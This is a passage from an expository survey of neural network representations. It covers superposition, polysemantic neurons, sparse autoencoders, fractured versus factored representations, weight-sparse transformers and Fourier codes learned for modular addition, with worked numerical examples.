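Since so many solutions are equally accurate, accuracy alone doesn't explain why real networks and brains often have representations that reflect the task. Braun and colleagues tested three possible advantages of such representations. Noise in the inputs passes through the overall map *W*₂*W*₁, so its effect depends only on that map and not on how the map is split between the two layers. Performance on new data also depends only on the overall map, so neither of these advantages rules out representations unrelated to the task.

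Robustness to noise in the weights, by contrast, forces the representation to reflect the task. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has to copy the number 1. Its input and output weights could be 10 and 0.1, or 1 and 1. An error of 0.1 in the output weight changes the output by 0.1 × 10 = 1 in the first case but by only 0.1 in the second. Large hidden activity magnifies errors in the output weights, and large output weights magnify errors in the input weights. Braun and colleagues proved that, for a suitable scaling of the noise, the minimum representation-norm solutions, and no others, minimize the expected error it causes.

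Even this doesn't determine whether the representation is local or distributed. In both task-specific classes, the hidden activity is unique only up to a rotation or reflection, which preserves all distances. For example, the squared weights in each of the two small copying networks add up to 4, the lowest possible total for the task, and noise in the weights harms both networks equally, but only one of them has a unit for each item.

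Most networks apply a nonlinear function at each hidden unit, which limits the rotation argument. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, would turn the rotated activity (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71), and the output weights could no longer undo the rotation exactly. One can still change the hidden layer without changing the output by swapping units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, adding copies of a unit, or adding units whose outgoing weights are zero.

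Braun and colleagues therefore also tested networks with this rule on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units, starting from small weights, and its hidden activity grouped the images by digit. They then adjusted the network until its hidden activity for 1,024 training images, displayed together, looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every image in the training set the same label as before, which they had required throughout the adjustment.

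A stricter test used only changes that preserve the output for every training image, and applied them to networks trained from eight random starts. With almost no noise, none of the changes affected accuracy on test images. Noise in the inputs harmed only networks with extra weights for input patterns that never occur in the training images. Noise in the weights harmed networks with rescaled, silent or duplicated units more than the original networks. Duplicating units averaged out some of this noise but also added noisy weights, so redundancy that helps against the loss of a unit may not help against small errors in all the weights.

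The elephants show that such a network is possible, but they are not evidence that training would ever produce one, since Braun and colleagues had to search for them deliberately.

### Two skulls

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks trained by a standard method with networks that people bred on Picbreeder, a website where users saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they found interesting as parents of the next generation. A small network drew each image by computing each pixel's colour from its position and its distance from the centre. To produce the next generation, the software made random changes to the weights and connections of the chosen networks.

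One of these networks outputs a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it into ordinary layers without changing its output. They then gave a network with the same architecture new random weights and trained it to produce the same picture. They used stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, which bases each weight update on a small random sample of the data. The two pictures look identical. Because the only inputs are positions, researchers can also plot any hidden unit's activity across the whole image to see what the unit contributes.

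In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the skull's eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patches, and the two sides do not match until the final layer. Changing one weight in the bred network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. Changing any single weight in the trained network distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

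Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal representation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle a single regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

The trained network probably differs from the bred one by more than a rotation of the same features, which would keep any single unit from showing them. Kumar and colleagues considered this possibility and looked at the hidden activity along other axes. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that does not depend on examining one unit or weight at a time. The trained network's skull still fell apart, while the bred network's skull still changed in meaningful ways.

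Both networks use distributed storage. In the bred network, for example, the weight that opens the mouth affects many pixels on both sides of the face. The networks differ in which features share weights. Related features share them in the bred network, while in the trained network the two halves of the face are largely separate and unrelated details interfere with each other.

The evidence comes from a few small networks with unusual histories. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning matters, because symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before anything that looked like a skull. They do not claim that gradient descent must always fracture a representation. Earlier work by Woolley and Stanley, which they cite, also counts against blaming gradient descent alone, because the breeding software produced networks more bloated than the originals when it had to reproduce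 a fixed target image without human choices.

Kumar and colleagues also look for fracture in language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. The model may use separate machinery for similar sums. But a model that gets one of these sums wrong computes a different function from a model that gets both right, so such failures are weaker evidence for the third view than two networks with the same output but different representations.

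Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that even if two networks have the same output, their internal representations affect what happens when they learn something new. They began with the earlier example, in which two hidden units, one for each sign, strip the sign from a number. They built this solution by hand inside a larger network and trained other networks of the same size from scratch.

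They then retrained each network, using only positive numbers, to output a quarter of the input instead of the whole input, and afterwards trained it back. After 20 rounds of this, they tested each network on the original task with negative numbers. The hand-built network had forgotten much less than the others. It adds its two halves together and passes the sum through the same later weights, so a change learned from positive numbers can also apply to negative numbers.

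This worked well only when the target changed in small steps, and smaller steps did not help the ordinary trained networks. The hand-built solution lost its advantage when Lehman and Stanley retrained the networks towards a saw-tooth pattern that did not fit it. The function a network computed on the original data did not determine how it would respond to new data, because its representation also made a difference.

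### Training does not choose at random

A defender of function approximation can reply that most of these solutions are irrelevant, because training doesn't pick among them at random. The previous section's evidence that separately trained networks develop similar representations supports this. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, proved an extreme case. They considered linear networks of different widths and depths that sit between fixed outer layers and receive differently transformed versions of the same data. Almost all the lowest-error solutions have representations that do not match, but in the solutions that stochastic gradient descent favours, the representations all match perfectly, apart from a rotation and an overall change of scale.

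The proof uses an approximation to gradient descent with small steps. It identifies the solutions that this approximation favours but doesn't prove that training reaches them. Experiments on linear networks are consistent with the result.

Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, provide a simple example of how training makes the choice. Suppose a network with two weights has to copy a number, and the training answers contain random errors. Any two weights whose product is 1 are equally accurate on average. However, the random errors keep jolting the weights, and they jolt some pairs harder than others. The average squared size of the gradient, which sets the size of each jolt, is

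4(*w*₁² + *w*₂²).

For weights of 2 and 0.5 this is 17, and for weights of 1 and 1 it is 8. In experiments, the weights quickly reached a product of 1, then drifted slowly until both were close to 1 or both close to −1.

This reply still implies that something besides the function determines the representation. Ziyin and Chuang showed that perfect matching fails if training also penalizes large weights, or if it reduces the average error smoothly, without random noise. Arditi and colleagues changed only how they wrote the weights, replacing each table of weights with a product of two tables. The network could still compute exactly the same functions, but training arrived at a different solution.

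The reply also doesn't determine which rotation the network learns. Arditi and colleagues trained networks with 16 inputs from 16 random starts, with equal noise in every output. The first layer came close to a pure rotation or reflection, but not to any particular one. Penalizing large weights brought it close to a plain copy of the input, with one hidden unit per input. The penalty favoured copying because each layer in this architecture already passed its input along unchanged, and its weights only recorded departures from that.

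If nothing favours a particular rotation of a layer's activity, we should expect a distributed representation, because very few rotations line up each item with a single unit. For example, a random rotation in a layer of 100 units typically leaves even the most active unit with only about 8% of an item's squared activity. Random starting weights and a training rule that treats all directions alike would then be enough to spread items over many units, even if the spreading had no benefit. This is probably the best case for saying that distributed representations arise almost by default. It applies to linear networks, where all directions are alike. In most networks, the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, so training can favour a local code or work against one.

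## What makes trained networks share neurons between features

If a function can be computed using different representations, something other than the function must determine which one a network learns. An inductive bias is anything that makes training more likely to reach one solution than others that fit the data equally well.

Many neurons in trained networks respond to unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They usually describe what a network represents in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "contains a dog", that corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. A polysemantic neuron helps represent several unrelated features.

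### More features than units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested an idea that others had already suggested: networks share neurons because they have more useful features than neurons. Superposition is their name for representing more features than there are units, by giving the features overlapping directions. Their toy network takes a list of feature values *x*, squeezes it into a smaller hidden layer and tries to rebuild it:

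output = ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*).

Each column of the matrix *W* is one feature's direction in the hidden layer. Its transpose, *Wᵀ*, converts the hidden layer back into features, and *b* shifts each output. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared error, with more weight on features that the experimenters labelled important.

Suppose three features share two hidden units. Their directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, and *b* is zero. The overlap between any two directions is −0.5, so each output receives its own feature's value minus half the sum of the other two.

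| Features present | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network reconstructs a single feature exactly and two features at half strength each. When all three are present, they cancel in the hidden layer, leaving it in the same state as when none is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that no decoder could tell those two cases apart.

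The network could instead give two features a unit each, drop the third and always output its average value. Which solution is better depends on how often the features occur. If they occur independently and always have the value 1 when present, the expected squared errors are:

| Chance that each feature is present | Drop one feature | Share, at 120 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.004 |
| 33% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
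| 50% | 0.25 | 0.56 |

Sharing neurons is better than dropping a feature when each feature is present less than a third of the time. Without the ReLU, sharing is never better, because when only one feature is present the network would output 1, −0.5, −0.5, a squared error of 0.5 every time. Dropping one of three equally common features gives an error of 1 only a third of the time, or about 0.33 on average.

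Elhage and colleagues saw this pattern in trained networks with five features of unequal importance and two hidden units. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU represented only as many features as they had hidden units, however rare the features were.

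In another experiment, two features had to be represented by one hidden unit. As Elhage and colleagues varied the second feature's importance and the rarity of both, the network switched abruptly between using the unit for the first feature only, for both, and for the second only. Features that tended to occur together got directions at right angles where there was room, while those that never did got opposite directions, since interference between them did no harm.

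*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) measures how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. Three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane have two-thirds of a dimension each, which adds up to the two dimensions available. Shi and colleagues explain that, in the simplified model the paper analyses, sharing helps only if the features' values have heavier tails than a bell curve. A feature that is usually 0 and occasionally +1 or −1 meets this condition if it is nonzero less than a third of the time. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) later proved upper and lower bounds on the error of such networks. The bounds are tight when features are very rare.

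The toy network always had the same target function, reproducing its input, but its representation of the features changed with the data, the number of units and the use of a ReLU. This counts against the claim that function approximation alone produces distributed representations, but it also shows that a network benefits from learning them when it has too few units and the features are rare.

A network can have polysemantic neurons even when it is not short of neurons. The rotated network in the previous section had two units for two items, yet both units responded to both items. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this kind of rotation as one of three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

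### Finding the features of a real network

Elhage and colleagues chose the features of their toy network themselves. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so researchers estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild the activity *x* of one layer of the first:

*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*), *x*′ = *Dz*.

The list *z* is longer than *x*. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x*′ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the numbers in *z*. The penalty drives most of them to zero, so the autoencoder builds each pattern of activity from a few of the directions in *D*, its dictionary.

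In the example with three features, the directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The second feature activates both hidden units, and each hidden unit helps represent more than one feature, so the code is distributed. An autoencoder with these three directions in its dictionary turns the activity (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 1, 0), with one unit for each feature. A code can therefore be distributed over neurons and still separate cleanly into features.

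Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer holds. Their count gives less weight to features that are rarely or weakly active. Four equally active features count as 4, but if one of the four accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, they count as about 1.2. In toy networks with known features, the estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true values.

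Bereska and colleagues then tested transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on reversing and sorting short sequences. As they reduced the number of dimensions, the number of features per dimension rose to about one and stopped there, and further reductions made the networks fail. They think this is because the features in these tasks are active on almost every input, a case in which the toy model predicts no benefit from sharing. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, one layer held about 20 times as many features as neurons. Such totals depend on the size of the autoencoder, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than the totals themselves.

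*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) looked for superposition without an autoencoder. A language model's final layer has a direction for each token (a word or piece of a word), and more than fifty thousand tokens must fit into a few thousand dimensions at most. In four families of open models, the average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly in proportion to 1/width. The part of the models' prediction error that depends on size also fell almost in proportion to 1/width (the fitted exponent was 0.91, and exact proportion would give 1), as the paper's version of the toy model predicts for strong superposition.

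The overlaps are weak evidence that training arranged the directions, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/width. The match in prediction error is more interesting, but as Shi and colleagues note, it does not show that interference between features causes the error throughout the network.

### Sharing with room to spare

Features can share neurons even when a network has more neurons than features. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* traces this to the random weights with which training starts, and calls it incidental polysemanticity. The experiments used a network like the toy model, but with an added penalty on activity. By chance, each feature begins with one neuron that responds to it slightly more than the others do. Training strengthens large weights more than small ones, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount, so that neuron ends up as the only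 one representing the feature.

Two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, may start with the same leading neuron. If the neuron is positive for one and negative for the other, it can remain the leading neuron for both, because the ReLU at the output removes the interference. If the signs are the same, the neuron usually ends up representing the stronger feature, and the other feature moves elsewhere.

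With *n* features and *m* neurons, two features have the same leading neuron with probability 1/*m*, and half the time their signs differ. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features, so about *n*²/(4*m*) pairs should end up sharing a neuron. For 256 features, that is about 64 pairs with 256 neurons and 4 pairs with 4,096 neurons. The experiments covered this range and agreed well with the formula.

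Each training input contained only one feature, so a shared neuron never caused an error. A picture of a dog beside an aeroplane would add a positive and a negative signal to the same neuron, and the two would cancel. Enough such pictures should train the network to use separate neurons for the two features. Incidental sharing is therefore most likely between features that rarely occur together.

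### Noise and dropout

Noise also favors mixing features. Suppose three units store two numbers, *a* and *b*, and any one unit may fail. If the units hold *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, both numbers can be recovered after any single failure, as long as we know which unit failed. With only one number per unit, the same protection takes four units, two for each number. Mixing therefore saves a unit but makes the code harder to interpret.

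Dropout, a common training method, deliberately creates this kind of failure by silencing a random fraction of the units at each step. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) argues that dropout favours redundant, polysemantic codes, because a code with one feature per neuron loses every feature whose neuron is silenced. The random switching of units in Hinton's 1986 word network may have had the same effect.

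Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced superposition. In networks with 16 to 128 hidden units, trained on a set of small logic tasks, it cut the number of features by up to half. Accuracy also fell. The drop was sharpest in narrow networks. They attribute the loss of features to each feature occupying more neurons, which left room for fewer of them.

### Activation functions, optimisers and penalties

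Activation functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, so the rotation argument does not hold exactly for most networks. Elhage and colleagues argue that this encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. The neuron that responds to both lipstick and wild boars, for example, is in a network that uses such functions.

The activation function also matters. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Elhage's group gave language models a different activation function. A larger share of neurons then responded to a single recognizable concept, and the models predicted text as well as before.

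The optimiser, the rule for changing the weights, can also treat the directions of single neurons differently from other directions. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the hidden layer just rotates each step. Adam, a popular optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is steadily (1, 0.1), Adam moves both by about the same amount. If the layer were rotated so that the whole gradient fell on one weight, Adam would move only that one. The path of training with Adam therefore depends on which directions correspond to single neurons.

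Penalties differ in the same way. A penalty on squared weights is the same for a local code and a rotated one, but a penalty on absolute values favours the local code. The absolute-value penalty is 1 for a feature that uses one neuron with a weight of 1, and about 1.41 for a feature that uses two neurons with weights of about 0.71.

A penalty on squared weights can still change how many features a network represents. Liu and colleagues trained toy networks on 1,000 features with 10 to 100 hidden units and varied the weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and which Hinton had used in the family-tree network. With strong weight decay, the networks represented roughly as many features as they had units. With little or negative weight decay, they represented nearly all 1,000. The target function and the data were the same in both cases.

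The way training counts errors also matters. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which networks with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rare features. In 2025, a network appeared to do better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the other 50, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. A 2026 follow-up found that the target had accidentally mixed the features, and the advantage disappeared when the experimenters removed the mixing.

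Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained networks on the unmixed task with different measures of error. With squared error, the network again handled half of the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

If a network drops 50 of 100 features, with an error of 1 on each, the errors add up to 50 whether they are squared or raised to the fourth power. If it instead shared neurons and had an error of 0.75 on all 100 features, the squares would add up to about 56 and the fourth powers to about 32. Sharing neurons therefore gives a lower total than dropping features when errors are raised to the fourth power, but not when they are squared.

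### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent neuron sharing in language models by removing most of the connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could use only a few connections, which discouraged spreading a concept over many neurons.

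The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could perform it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code about equally well. In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects an opening mark and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network copies that signal to the end of the string.

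Another circuit counts open brackets to decide whether a list lies inside another list. It averages over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the count and cause a mistake. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. This suggests that the dense models may use a similar method, even though their weights are much harder to read.

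Dense weights are therefore not essential for learning these tasks, but the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Some sharing also remained. The four main parts of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread across several neurons that also had other functions.

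Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined single weights in such models. They set one weight to zero, found the text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered mostly around words such as "called" and "shouted". They counted a rule only if it also worked on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
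|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 15% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Forcing weights to zero made the remaining weights several times more likely to have a single role that a short rule could describe, but about nine in ten of them still had no reliable rule. Some of these may have a single role that is hard to state as a short rule, so the figures do not directly measure how many weights are shared.

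### Several words at once

Some networks learn selective units without any restriction on their weights. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues report that a network with feedback connections learned highly selective units when they trained it to keep several words in memory at once.

Their explanation is the superposition catastrophe, in which patterns that are active together blend into something ambiguous. (Here "superposition" means that several patterns are active at once, not that there are more features than units.) For example, suppose four units represent four words:

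- Word A: 1, 1, 0, 0
- Word B: 0, 0, 1, 1
- Word C: 1, 0, 1, 0
- Word D: 0, 1, 0, 1

A and B together give 1, 1, 1, 1, and so do C and D, so the combined pattern doesn't show which pair is active. Feldman objected to this cross-talk in 1986. In an example from the University of Bristol, one unit stands for RACHEL, another for MONICA and a third for JOEY, and all three can be active without confusion. Bowers suggests that the cortex may have learned selective codes for the same reason, to support short-term memory.

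This is strong evidence that training does not always produce a distributed representation, and it fits the toy model well. In the example with three features and two units, sharing was better when features were rare and worse when each was present half the time. Overlap does more harm in a network that must often keep several things active at once. Such a network can still use a distributed code if only a few of many possible features are active at a time, because the ambiguity depends on how many patterns overlap and how closely.

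Garagnani (2024), in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks*, goes further, arguing that standard networks without feedback connections cannot hold several concepts active at once. This claim is hard to reconcile with the toy network, which has no feedback connections but can at least approximately reconstruct inputs with several features present.

### How far feature directions explain large models

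Sparse autoencoders also work on large models. Bereska and colleagues note that researchers extracted millions of interpretable features from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and obtained similar results with OpenAI's GPT-4. Turning features up or down changes a model's behaviour in predictable ways, so the model's later layers do respond to these directions.

Explaining how features work together has been harder. Gao and colleagues describe an attempt to explain a model's behaviour with circuits of autoencoder features, which took thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections. Later work traced simpler paths through commercial models, but usually for one prompt at a time, and it did not fully explain what determines which earlier words the models use.

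It is also uncertain whether autoencoders find the features that a network uses. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders whose directions hardly moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions. An autoencoder may also rebuild a layer's activity accurately using different directions from those that produced it.

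The penalty on activity can itself mix features. Suppose "bread" and "butter" have directions at right angles and almost always occur together, each with a strength of 1. Two separate dictionary entries would have a total activity of 2. One entry pointing halfway between the two directions would rebuild the same pattern with an activity of 1.41, so merging them lowers the penalty. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that such errors come from features often occurring together, even if they are not correlated, and that autoencoders can also split one feature into several.

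Some apparent sharing may be an artefact of how researchers count features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that when two inputs containing ambiguous words activated the same apparently polysemantic neuron, they had a word form in common about 57% of the time. A neuron that responds to the word "bank", for example, may look as if it represents both rivers and money. In sparse autoencoders, 18% to 36% of active features still failed to separate different senses of a word, and making the dictionary four times larger barely helped.

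Not every feature has a single direction, either. Shi and colleagues cite evidence from language models that some quantities vary along curves and that some concepts need several dimensions. Nobody yet knows how common such features are. A dictionary of separate directions can approximate a curve by placing many entries along it, but one continuous quantity then appears as a collection of unrelated features.

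## What Fourier components in trained networks show

Some of the curves researchers have found inside language models are circles. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in their usual order. A position on a circle works like the phase of a wave. Networks trained on quite different tasks represent things by their phases at a few frequencies, although nobody designed them to. This seems at first to favour the holographic view, since holograms also have a Fourier code.

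A description of a neural network can involve waves in different ways. A mathematician may use them to describe the function the network has to learn. The network may compute with periodic quantities, as a clock does. Or it may store separate memories as interference patterns, as a holographic plate stores pictures. Pribram's theory requires stored interference patterns, and evidence for the other two uses does not show that a network has them.

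### Waves as a description of the target

Cybenko's theorem left open how many hidden units a network needs. The statistician Andrew Barron supplied an estimate in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1993). Write the target function as a sum of waves, multiply the strength of each wave by its frequency, and add up the results to get a number *C*. Barron proved that, for inputs within a distance *r* of zero, some network with *n* S-shaped hidden units has a mean squared error of at most

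(2*rC*)²/*n*.

For the target cos(ω*x*), *C* equals ω, so a wave with ten times the frequency needs 100 times as many units for the same error bound. Doubling the number of units halves the bound however many inputs the function has, although *C* itself often grows with the number of inputs. Barron also considered combining functions chosen in advance. For the hardest targets with a given *C*, the squared error then shrinks no faster than *n* to the power −2/*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, halving the error can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many functions.

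This is a good argument for networks that adjust their own hidden units, so it supports the function-approximation view. It is irrelevant to holograms because the hidden units in the theorem are S-curves, and the waves only measure how difficult the target is to approximate.

### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo *p* means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by *p*, as a clock does with hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave the first full account of how a network learns it. They trained a small transformer on 30% of all pairs of numbers modulo 113. The network soon memorized those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

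Each number has its own input unit, so the input doesn't reveal that 5 comes after 4. Training gives each number *a* a position on several circles,

cos(2π*ka*/*p*), sin(2π*ka*/*p*),

with one circle for each of a few frequencies *k*. Later layers combine the positions of *a* and *b* using the identities

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*,
sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.

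The result is the position of *a* + *b*. The network needs no separate step to find the remainder, because going all the way round a circle leads back to the same place. Each possible answer *c* then gets a score, the sum over the chosen frequencies of

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*),

and the highest score wins. Take *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1.

| Answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1, 2 | *k* = 1, 2, 3 |
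|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick out the right answer, but neighbouring answers score almost as high. Adding more frequencies widens the gap, because the waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

The network trained to add modulo 113 used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues tested whether it depended on them by removing Fourier components from its final scores. Removing any one of the five raised the prediction error considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. For 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing their activity with values from a formula raised the error by only 3%. These interventions changed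 the network's performance as the explanation predicted, which is strong evidence that it computes with waves.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and argued that some networks use another, the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply quantities that depend on *a* by quantities that depend on *b*. The Pizza only has to average the two positions, which gives a point inside the circle, and find which slice of the disc contains it. For example, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both come to 4 o'clock on an ordinary clock face, and both pairs average to a point in the direction of 2.

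Opposite hours cause trouble. The pairs 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, both average to the centre of the clock, though their sums are different. In general the Pizza multiplies each frequency's score by

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)|,

which in the example modulo 7 lowers the right answer's score from 1 to 0.62 when *k* = 1. Using several frequencies makes up for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

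These networks all learned the same function, but Zhong and colleagues found that the method each used depended on its width and on the strength of its attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in its input. In a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, against 75% for the Clock formula. Among transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers passed a test for circular codes. A network could fail this strict test by mixing two frequencies in the same direction of activity, so these percentages probably understate how common Fourier codes are.

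In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues found that Clock and Pizza networks are more alike than earlier work had suggested. They examined one of each that Zhong's group had trained. In both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the same flat disc, which is what adding two positions on a circle produces. A pure Clock would put every pair of numbers with the same sum at one point on the rim, and they concluded that this does not happen in practice. But a network with a different architecture, which received its two numbers side by side without adding them first, formed a doughnut-shaped surface that kept the two positions separate.

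*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes a strategy that covers all these cases. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the right one. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Waves do something similar, but with gradual boundaries between likely and unlikely candidates, and this works even when *p* is prime.

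McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six random frequencies modulo 113 have a 95% chance of scoring the right answer at least 0.6 above every other answer, and 14 frequencies are enough for at least that margin when the modulus is a million. But networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number used every available frequency. Adding a layer or trainable input codes sharply reduced the number of frequencies, so the function alone did not determine how many a network used.

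### Why shifts lead to waves

Replacing each of four numbers in a ring with the average of its two neighbours turns the click from the first section, (4, 0, 0, 0), into (0, 2, 0, 2), which has a different shape. But the constant (1, 1, 1, 1) stays the same, the slow wave (2, 0, −2, 0) becomes zero, and the fast wave (1, −1, 1, −1) only changes sign. Averaging treats every position in the ring alike, and any linear operation with this property can change the strength and phase of each wave but not its frequency. In Fourier coordinates, a problem with many interacting parts therefore becomes a set of small separate problems.

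Modular addition has the same symmetry, since raising *a* by 1 always shifts the answer round by 1. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces how this symmetry affects training. The example statistics that drive the main weight changes are themselves shifts, so training acts on each frequency almost independently.

Multiplication modulo *p* is a useful test of this explanation because it has a different symmetry. Researchers had found that networks trained on it seemed to use nearly all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had used the wrong Fourier transform. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are arranged in this order, multiplication becomes addition around a ring of six, and the network's code uses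 only a few frequencies. The waves that a network learns depend on the task, whereas a lens applies the same Fourier transform to any picture.

Several theorems derive such codes from symmetry, under different conditions. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied the margin, which is the smallest gap on any example between the scores of the right answer and its nearest rival, with the overall size of the weights fixed. They proved that in every network with the largest possible margin, each neuron uses one frequency and every frequency has at least one neuron. The proof assumes one hidden layer with at least 4(*p* − 1) units that square their input (448 for *p* = 113), training on all pairs, and an unusual measure of weight size. They also constructed a network of this kind that fits every example without a sparse Fourier code, but its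 margin is smaller. Under these assumptions, maximizing the margin therefore guarantees the code, but fitting the function alone does not.

That theorem identifies the best solution but doesn't prove that training finds it. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how training arrives at a solution. Within each neuron, one frequency comes to dominate the others, and it tends to be the one that starts out strongest and with its input and output phases best aligned. In a 512-neuron network trained on addition modulo 23, each neuron ended up with one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), the same researchers extended the proof to any finite group, meaning any finite set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations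 and reflections of a square. This proof assumes two layers, squaring units, random starting weights and the complete table of answers, and it relies on an approximation that holds while the network's outputs are small.

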